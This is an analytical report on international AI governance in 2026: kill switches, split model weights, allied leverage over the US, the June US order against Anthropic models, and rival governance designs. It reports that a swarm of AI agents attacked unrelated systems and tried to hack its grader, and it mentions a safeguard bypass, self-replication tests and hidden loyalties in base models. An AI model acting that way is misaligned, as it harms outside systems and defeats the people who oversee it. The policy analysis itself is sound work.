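The founders would have to decide how many leaders must agree before the switch works. If one is enough, a hacker or a confused official in any of the nine countries could shut down the project. If it takes four, the allies may not agree in time. The table assumes that each of the nine has an independent 1% chance a year of pressing the switch wrongly, and that each of the eight allies has a 50% chance of recognising a real American takeover in time.

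| Leaders who must agree | Chance of a false shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping a real takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 0.0001% | 63.7% |

Requiring two leaders looks like a good compromise on these numbers. But the eight allies would probably rely on similar intelligence, much of it from the United States, so they might all miss the same takeover.

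The switch also has to work when the country hosting the data centre doesn't want it to. American engineers could disconnect it, or American officials could copy the model to a data centre that has no switch. The project's chips would probably come from Nvidia, an American company, so the allies would need to inspect the hardware themselves to be sure nobody had built in a way to bypass the switch.

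A kill switch becomes harder to use as people rely more on AI. If the project's models ran hospitals and power grids in Canada, a Canadian prime minister would hesitate to shut them all down over a suspicion. A better switch might stop research and training but leave ordinary services running. The threat to use it would be more believable, but the United States would keep the models it already had.

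MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse to accept shared kill switches. His footnotes mention an alternative from his colleague Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would give the allies much less power. If they destroyed the half of the project's computing power outside the United States, Washington would still have the other half. Algorithms improving sixfold a year, as estimated earlier, would make up the loss in less than five months.

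MacAskill's other safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody can decrypt them unless six founders cooperate. He suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret, but one person learns nothing because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six people, the founders would use a curve that takes six points to determine. In practice they would probably encrypt the weights with a short key and split only the key.

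This solves one problem with sharing a model among governments, because a thief who broke into one capital would get nothing useful. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of stealing each founder's share, the chance of getting at least six of the nine would be about one in 16,000. But if four founders lost or destroyed their shares, nobody could decrypt that copy again.

Splitting the weights protects a model in storage, but much less in use. The chips need the actual weights to answer a question or continue training, so the founders have to unlock them first. Special hardware can keep the weights encrypted until they reach the chip, but someone with physical control of the building and help from the chip's designer might still extract them. If the United States did this, it would no longer need the other founders' permission to use that model.

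Split weights would therefore help most before a new model goes into use, when the allies could refuse to unlock it until they had tested it. They would also help if the chips regularly deleted the weights and needed fresh approval to continue. The allies could then stop the AI just by not renewing their approval, which is easier than agreeing to shut it down, but a failed communication link could also shut it down.

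### What leverage do allies have?

If the United States ignored the rules, its allies would have to rely on what they can withhold from it. MacAskill lists several threats they could make, either to get the United States to sign the agreement or to enforce it later.

| Threat | How soon it would hurt | Likely American response |
|---|---|---|
| Stop selling machines and parts for making chips | Months to years, because existing chips keep working | Withhold American parts that allied manufacturers need |
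| Close markets to American AI | Weeks to months | Impose tariffs or cut allies off from American models |
| Ban citizens from working on American projects | Weeks, if they obey | Offer them citizenship, or replace them with AI |
| Build a rival AI project | Years | Restrict the sale of American chips |
| Sell chip-making equipment to China | Years | Impose sanctions or withdraw military protection |

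Cutting off the chip supply is the allies' strongest threat, but it would take effect slowly. If allies stopped all new chips from reaching the United States, American developers would, at the growth rates given earlier, lose the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power but keep the sixfold annual gain from better algorithms. Progress that would have taken a year would take about 18 months. That delay would matter a great deal in a long dispute, but the cutoff would come too late if the United States were already a few months from superintelligence.

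South Korea could put pressure on the United States faster than the Netherlands could. Each new AI chip needs high-speed memory, most of which comes from the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. Factories that already have lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, however, could go on using them for some time. ASML could make a cutoff take effect sooner by refusing to service those machines, but many of them are in Taiwan and South Korea, so this would hurt other allies first. ASML also makes some essential parts in California, and the US government has already used its influence over the company to limit sales to China.

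MacAskill also lists threats of force, including cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Such threats seem far-fetched from countries that rely on American troops for their defence. He replies that governments facing total disempowerment would behave very differently from governments today. This is reasonable, but they would have to recognise their position before the United States became too strong to threaten.

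The allies would have the most leverage before they signed an agreement. MacAskill suggests that a few democracies first form their own coalition and then negotiate with Washington together. The Netherlands alone would be vulnerable to American pressure, but Washington would find it much harder to punish the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany at once without damaging its own chip supply. To keep that leverage, they would have to resist American efforts to move the chip industry to the United States.

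They would also need to know what American developers were building. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that the most capable models often stay inside the companies that made them. Even when outsiders can test a model, they may disagree about the result. Researchers at Fudan University found that two models could copy themselves without human help, but Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the same models and concluded that neither had crossed that threshold. Under the draft treaty, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived, and similar disagreements could delay its decision for months.

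### The June 2026 access order

The allies got an unexpected demonstration of American power over AI in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it turned both off for everyone.

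The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that the order made no exception for the other G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy), despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. The G7 leaders were about to meet. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order kept allies from using an American model for something they could already do with a Chinese one.

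Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have known things it didn't share. But an American criminal could have used the same trick, so banning only foreigners was a strange way to deal with it. Export controls may have been the quickest legal tool available.

On 26 June the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, before anyone else. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the terms given by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to search for security weaknesses and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use. It also promised US agencies computing power for their own tests and earlier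 access to powerful new models. The published terms gave allied governments no such rights.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The ban lasted less than three weeks and may have been clumsy rather than hostile. It broke no treaty, so it doesn't show that the United States would violate one. But the allies had no warning, no vote and no quick way to respond. Withholding machines or workers wouldn't have had much effect before the ban ended. The order also weakens the allies' threat to bar their citizens from working on American AI, since Washington was willing to deny foreign researchers at Anthropic access to the company's newest models.

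MacAskill's plan might not have prevented the order. The draft treaty makes deploying a model a major decision but doesn't mention withdrawing one. If withdrawal counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could have cut everyone off with its own votes alone. Allies would need copies of the model running on their own territory and guaranteed access that could end only through a vote they could block.

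### How the middle powers responded

The order strengthened an existing European campaign to depend less on American technology. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes allies arriving at the summit unsettled, their fears of an American off-switch confirmed. According to The News International, French and German intelligence agencies turned to European companies. Daniel Abbou, president of the European AI Forum, warned that those who don't control AI "will be controlled by it". The forum, an industry group whose members would benefit from more European spending, called for an immediate summit on technological sovereignty.

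Some governments want to build their own frontier models. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposed that mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", pool their computing power, researchers and data. Uppsala University (2026) explains the dilemma behind this idea: a country that adopts foreign AI risks being cut off by its supplier, but one that limits its use of AI risks falling irreversibly behind.

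The gap is large, even for a group of allies. The Paris Peace Forum put the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and the EU's at 5%. With equally good algorithms, that fifteenfold disadvantage would put the EU about 18 months behind at the sixfold annual growth rate, if it could combine all its chips in one project. Planned European data centres worth more than €20 billion would help. Even a model 18 months behind could be valuable, because an ally that could fall back on it would have less to fear from another order like the one in June.

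Other projects are at an early stage. According to the AI Governance Tracker, Canada and Finland agreed in April 2026 to explore working together on frontier models. The research organisation CFG described plans by France, Germany and the European Commission for a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative, due to begin in early 2026 with a focus on more reliable models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China individually, but can keep some freedom of choice by working together.

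Finland and Norway have mainly sought a say in the rules. On 21 September they launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website. It asks for mandatory testing of frontier models before companies deploy them, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

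By the next day, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had backed the call, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bello counted signatories from 29 countries in late October. The original list left out the United States, China, Britain and France but included Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. The last four would be founders of MacAskill's project, and together they would be just enough to block a major decision under his stricter rule.

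Britain has relied more on its technical skill and its closeness to Washington. It signed the US-backed San Francisco Declaration in November, and its AI Security Institute tests some American models before release. This early access gives Britain a better view of American AI than most allies have, but the June order showed that a country can help test a model and still lose the right to use it.

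On 9 November, governments and leading AI companies meeting in Paris promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another of serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026). The same day, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) reported that Norway would make frontier AI safety its priority when it leads Nordic and Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. The region's ministers also adopted a statement about relying too much on a few technology suppliers. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney then called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). On 23 November the UN held a summit on AI safety in Barbados, where Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the participants had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian appeal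 (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

These efforts could help allies see what American companies are building, especially if independent evaluators get access to models before release. They do much less to help allies respond. The September appeal does not commit its signatories to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets or take any other joint action if Washington ignores them.

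## Which designs for international AI governance handle the trade-off best?

Allies have few quick ways to restrain the United States inside a coalition it leads. Other designs would bring in China from the start, sell shares in AI companies to the whole world, or put an international body in charge of AI chips. The best alternative is probably an agreement between the United States and China that limits how powerful new AI can be and leaves the permitted work to many separate developers. Neither government is close to signing one. For now, more modest plans that could lead to such an agreement and defences that any country can build alone matter more.

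A good design would do five things:

- give developers less reason to race;
- keep dangerous capabilities from spreading;
- reassure rivals enough that they have no reason to attack;
- stop a few people from using AI to seize power;
- have a realistic chance of adoption.

### A US–China halt to work on superintelligence

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop work towards superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) researchers who drafted it think nobody knows how to align such a system, including any regulator or international body. They therefore see no safe way for a coalition to build one, however responsible its members are. They also point out that governments take strict precautions against risks far smaller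 than a 10% chance of human extinction, such as those from nuclear power.

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and developers would need approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10²². Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing models. These limits are strict enough that no company could repeat the training run of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The limit in the "Intelsat for AGI" plan is a thousand times higher.

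A limit on operations becomes weaker as algorithms improve. After two years at the sixfold annual rate given earlier, a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed 36 times as many at the start. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which is much harder than counting chips because a researcher can work out a better algorithm without a data centre.

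To enforce the training limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, gather them in monitored data centres, and track new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips by studying sales records and electricity use, making surprise inspections, and listening to whistleblowers. Inspectors would check whether each data centre was running existing models or training new ones.

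MIRI's researchers think this is practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive chips. But a training run at the treaty's limit needs far fewer. An Nvidia B200 chip working at half its top speed does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100 of them could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven weeks. Inspectors would have to find small clusters as well as giant data centres, including any built from the Nvidia chips already smuggled into China.

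Governments have also cheated on treaties they publicly supported. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention while running a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections, so the violation is a better argument for strict verification than against treaties.

The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's council and could later add other states with enough power or leverage. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would therefore offer security and access to AI infrastructure to governments that joined, and use sanctions, visa bans and chip controls against those that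 refused. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project.

The treaty would do well at slowing the race and reassuring China, because the United States would give up its lead and China would help run the system. Its effect on the concentration of power is less clear. MIRI's researchers concede that it creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the current path is riskier. The two governments would know the location of nearly every large group of AI chips, and a ruler could extend the monitoring of researchers to dissidents. But neither government would have a superintelligence, so anyone trying to seize power would still need the cooperation of many people.

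A long halt could also make a later race more dangerous, because developers below the limit could catch up while the leaders stood still. If three companies were near the frontier when the halt began and 20 were near it ten years later, a collapse of the treaty would start a much closer race than the one the halt had stopped.

The halt would also delay medical and economic benefits. Partly for this reason, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. Forethought suggests that an international project could limit only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. This would delay fewer benefits and attract more support from industry, but Forethought is unsure whether it is technically possible. A model that is generally good at programming and experiments will probably be good at AI research too.

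MIRI's researchers accept that governments don't yet have the political will for their proposed treaty. They offer it as a goal that governments could approach in stages, and as a text to have ready if that changes.

### Selling the world a share of AI companies

Nick Bostrom's 2025 model, "open global investment", would change much less. Private companies would keep building AI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or single them out for punitive taxes. Governments might help a single company get far ahead, or several companies might compete, which is close to the present situation. Anthropic's shares, for example, have traded publicly since November 2026.

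Bostrom argues that this model can work quickly because it relies on property rights, which courts and investors already understand. Wealthy, influential shareholders would also have a reason to oppose a government takeover. Chinese investors could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country, and so would profit from American success. Host governments could seize any data centres abroad if Washington broke its promises.

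Shares could give a rival less reason to attack, as in the earlier example of preventive war, because the rival would keep more if it were dominated. But this works only if the rival expects the winner to honour the shares. A project that built superintelligence could ignore its foreign shareholders as easily as it could break a treaty. Bostrom also accepts that China might keep building its own AI anyway.

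Open investment would spread wealth somewhat more widely than an American government project. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. A project that benefited all Americans equally and nobody else would score about 0.96, since Americans are about 4% of the world's people. Bostrom's rough estimate for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures are extremely high. People too poor to invest would depend on governments or charities to buy shares for them.

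Owning shares also doesn't guarantee control. In Bostrom's example, some shares have one vote each and others have 1,000. If the 1,000-vote shares made up just 1% of a company's stock, their holders would have 91% of the votes. A founder who kept that 1% could sell the rest to the public and still decide whom the company's AI obeys. Bostrom would ideally spread the votes as well as the profits, but founders and governments have strong reasons to resist that.

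If several companies compete, open investment does little to slow the race between them or protect their models from theft. Its main advantage is that it could prevent a worse outcome, such as a president taking over the leading company. That protection would be weakest when a takeover was most tempting. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in 2026 suggest that a government may not wait for superintelligence before trying to override a company's decisions.

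### One training project shared by many companies

A single project would be less dangerous if it could do less with its AI. Under one design, it would be allowed only to train base models (general-purpose systems that developers later adapt), test them for catastrophic risks, and build AI agents to help with that work. More than five private companies would turn the models into products, sell access to them, and test them for particular uses.

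Western developers would no longer race to train the largest model, because only the project could train it. Competition between the companies would keep prices down and give the public access to good AI. The project couldn't sell services, charge monopoly prices or use its profits and its AI to influence politics.

The design has three weaknesses:

- **The project would still have the best AI researchers.** Its agents would be working on their own successors, and a leader who controlled them could ignore the ban on other uses. Outside monitors would have to notice before the project became too strong to stop.
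- **Sharing the model makes it easier to steal.** At the 10% annual risk per site used earlier, giving copies to five companies would raise the chance of a theft from 10% to 47%. The project could keep the weights and let companies adapt the model remotely, but it could then cut them off.
- **One flaw could reach every product.** If someone gave the base model a hidden loyalty, the companies might all pass it on to their customers without knowing.

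Companies could also keep racing to improve the models after base training, and that later work now adds much of a model's skill at reasoning and using computers. The design does nothing to reassure China unless China joins. Still, the attempt to separate powerful AI from the power to use it is valuable, and a joint project such as "Intelsat for AGI" could adopt the same restriction.

### Control by the United Nations

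A project run by the United Nations would give far more countries a say, and China and Russia might fear it less than an American one. But no international organisation runs a frontier AI project today, and Bostrom doubts that the countries and companies now in the lead would hand over their advantage, or that a UN project could move fast enough to stay at the frontier. Its staff might also come from nearly 200 countries, which would make secrets hard to keep.

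UN voting rules also fit the task badly. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so the two-thirds majority needed for important decisions could come from states with less than a tenth of the world's people. In the Security Council, the United States or China could veto any action against its own violations. A new body could have different rules, but negotiating them could take years.

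The Toda Peace Institute proposes a more limited role. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin a process for verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards, and a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. That body would act more like the International Atomic Energy Agency than the owner of an AI project, and would concentrate much less power. It would still need access to American and Chinese laboratories, which only those two governments can guarantee.

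### An open coalition that Europe could start

Under a 2026 proposal, France, Britain, the European Union or any other willing governments would start a coalition that every country could join. The coalition would eventually put most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites under an international organisation. Only that organisation could supervise research above a certain scale, and the limit would fall as algorithms improved. Later, countries would get back a growing share of the computing power for approved uses, under quotas based partly on population and need.

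The model is the European Coal and Steel Community. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy and three smaller neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel industries, both essential for war, under a common High Authority. The Authority could act quickly, but ministers from the member states had to approve some decisions, and an assembly could dismiss it.

The proposed AI organisation would punish violations by restricting access to its models and then to computing power. To guard against abuse by the organisation, about 30% of its members could switch off its chips remotely. This low threshold is the design's best feature. Suppose there are 30 members, and each has an independent 50% chance of recognising a real takeover in time. There is a 99% chance that at least nine would recognise it, which is enough to switch off the chips. If a majority of 16 were needed, the chance would be only 43%.

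If the switches failed, individual states could bomb the data centres, which the organisation would build far from cities to limit deaths. This gives countries a last defence against a tyrannical world body, but it also lets one frightened government attack everyone's most valuable AI.

This would be very difficult to achieve, because a European coalition can't gather most of the world's AI computing power without the United States and China. The proposal would have the coalition pressure them by announcing, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development might lead it to intervene. Like deterrence by sabotage, this carries a risk of misjudgement. The members of the coal and steel community all joined voluntarily, whereas a European threat against American data centres would be either not credible or very dangerous.

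The early stages are more realistic. European governments could pool some chips, accept inspections at their own sites and invite others to join on equal terms. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate. A working inspection system in Europe would also give the US and China a tested design to copy.

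### Amodei's plan to slow down

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in as little as six months to a year, a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

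He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three parts, which could overlap:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. They would examine training methods as well as finished models, report incidents and check whether the company kept its promises.
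- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with legal help from their governments.
- **Agreement with China and other authoritarian states.** Democratic governments would seek limits that each side could verify.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and has begun working with them. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would also require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and would set the speed limits on automated AI research described earlier.

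Companies would first have to agree on what to slow down. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, mention limits on a model's abilities, on computing power, or on the share of resources that goes to new models. The choice matters a great deal because a limit on the share would still allow growth. If a company could use half its chips for development and its total grew 2.5-fold in a year, so would the number it could use for development. Leicht adds that if even one major developer refused to slow down, the danger would be almost as great as before.

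In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies decide. He thinks Amodei's concern is probably genuine but notes that it didn't stop Anthropic from preparing to sell shares. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose large fines. Without those powers, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

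Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who earned a fifth of that, $80,000, for similar work might soon want a job at the company. If the company or its investors paid evaluators more, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check.

Amodei asks governments to make evaluators compulsory, so this criticism applies mostly to the voluntary version. A law could go further by having a regulator choose and pay the evaluators, receive their reports directly, and bar them for several years from joining the company they evaluated. Karpf's broader point would still apply, because Anthropic would benefit if the law required its competitors to adopt practices it already had, but legislators can use Amodei's technical advice and write the rules themselves.

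### Would coordination among democracies help bring in China?

Common standards among democracies could make an agreement with China easier. The United States can't credibly offer to slow down while its companies are racing one another. Evaluators who had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would also know what inspectors need to see. A visible American slowdown might reduce China's fear of falling behind.

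But Amodei wants pacing to preserve the American lead and the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They think Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

Whether China stays second depends on whether an agreement slows AI progress or caps it. Suppose American and Chinese capabilities both double every six months and the United States is three months ahead, which makes American models about 1.4 times as capable. If both countries slow to one doubling a year, the ratio stays at 1.4 and the American lead grows to six months. If they instead agree that nobody may go beyond today's best American model, China can catch up in three months.

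| Agreement | American advantage after a year | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1.4 times | 3 months |
| Both double once a year | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| Neither may exceed today's best American model | None | None |

An equal limit on how fast each country advances its AI would protect the American lead, so China would have good reason to reject it. A common ceiling on AI capabilities would be fairer to China, but the United States would lose its lead. The ceiling could rise on an agreed schedule as safety research improved, and both countries could move to each new level on the same day. This would be a reasonable compromise for someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, but not for someone who mainly fears Chinese power.

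Amodei fears both. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic urges democracies not to "make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up", which a common ceiling would do. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful.

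China's foreign ministry first responded to the plan by calling Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". Singer thinks this reflects China's rivalry with the United States more than a settled view of the technology, and that Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended using the September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share some research, which the two countries can do regardless of which is ahead.

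Coordination among democracies is likely to make the world safer if its members are willing to relax chip controls in return for verified limits. It will probably do harm if they make those controls permanent, or agree on every rule before asking China to sign. Starting talks with China now, alongside talks among the democracies, would avoid some of that harm, and Amodei's plan doesn't rule this out.

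### Resilience instead of central control

Governments could also put less effort into controlling who builds AI and more into withstanding the harm it might do. The case for this is strongest if AI changes society slowly even when its abilities improve quickly. Sceptics of very rapid progress point out that new ideas take time to put into practice. A hospital, for instance, has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes before it can use a better AI well.

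Open-ended tasks could also slow AI's effects because their results are hard to check. A computer can quickly check a program or a mathematical proof, but a new education policy takes much longer to test.

If AI's effects do arrive slowly, a lead of a few months is much less dangerous than many advocates of a coalition believe, and there is less reason to give anyone central control. Governments could then concentrate on reforming institutions and making society more resilient, for example by installing security fixes sooner, screening orders for dangerous DNA, keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack, and giving courts enough expertise to oversee government AI.

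Britain is doing some of this. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that appeared to involve AI tools, the government ordered a review of every department's cyberdefences. A planned law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The November budget also included £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyberdefences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

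Such measures threaten no other country, so they don't provoke the rivalry that a leading coalition does. They also need no treaty, because a country that protects its power grid benefits even if no other country does the same. It benefits whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI that has escaped control.

But resilience doesn't slow the race, and defences take time to build. Amodei believes AI is already accelerating its own development, and computers can quickly check the results of many AI experiments. If this acceleration produced a superintelligence within months, reforms that take years would come too late. Defences also work less well against engineered pathogens. Governments should build these defences under any of the other designs, but relying on them alone would mean assuming that no intelligence explosion is coming.

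### Britain's G20 plan

The next attempt at a global agreement will come through the G20, which includes the United States, China and most other large economies. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office lists four goals:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
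- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact would be inclusive and would not put anyone in charge of the technology. Independent checks would also help governments develop the verification needed for stricter limits. But the four goals don't include a limit on training, a penalty for breaking the rules or any restriction on automated AI research, even though Burnham describes AI that builds itself as a "dangerous tipping point".

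The first obstacle is US opposition. A White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Burnham's plan for global rules also conflicts with Trump's position, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026), although Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same UN speech in which he presented the plan. The partnership may give Britain more influence in Washington, but it could also lead China to doubt Britain's neutrality.

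Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs both the United States and China to take part. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and tight deadlines as serious obstacles. An agreement without the two leading AI powers could still improve incident reporting among its members, but it would leave most frontier development outside the rules.

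Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. Under Forethought's plan for one kind of emergency, the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties for an intelligence explosion.

A month is very little time to negotiate a treaty. The San Francisco conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, and the great powers had already written a draft. The pause would also use about a third of the 93-day American lead measured in December 2026. Governments would therefore need draft treaties, inspection methods and lists of negotiators ready before the thresholds were crossed. MIRI's treaty could help with this preparation even if no government would sign it today.

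### How the designs compare

The ratings below are judgements. The first four columns assume governments adopt the design and it works roughly as intended, while the last rates the chance of adoption in the next few years. The designs that would do most to slow the race are the hardest to adopt, because they require the leaders to give up an advantage. The pacing plan has the best chance of leading to something stronger, provided its evaluators answer to governments and its limits eventually apply to China on equal terms.

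| Design | Slows racing | Limits proliferation | Reassures rivals | Prevents seizure of power | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition of democracies | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Medium |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Partly | Well | Partly | Partly, if allies' votes count | Low |
| US–China halt | Very well | Well | Well | Partly | Very low |
| Open global investment, several companies | Poorly | Poorly | Partly | Partly | High |
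| Shared training project | Well within the West | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Low |
| UN-led project | Well | Partly | Well | Partly | Very low |
| Open coalition started by Europe | Well | Well | Partly | Well, if the off-switches work | Very low |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Partly | Poorly | Depends on the terms for China | Partly | Medium for evaluators, low for a deal with China |
| Resilience | Poorly | Poorly, but reduces the harm | Well | Partly | High |
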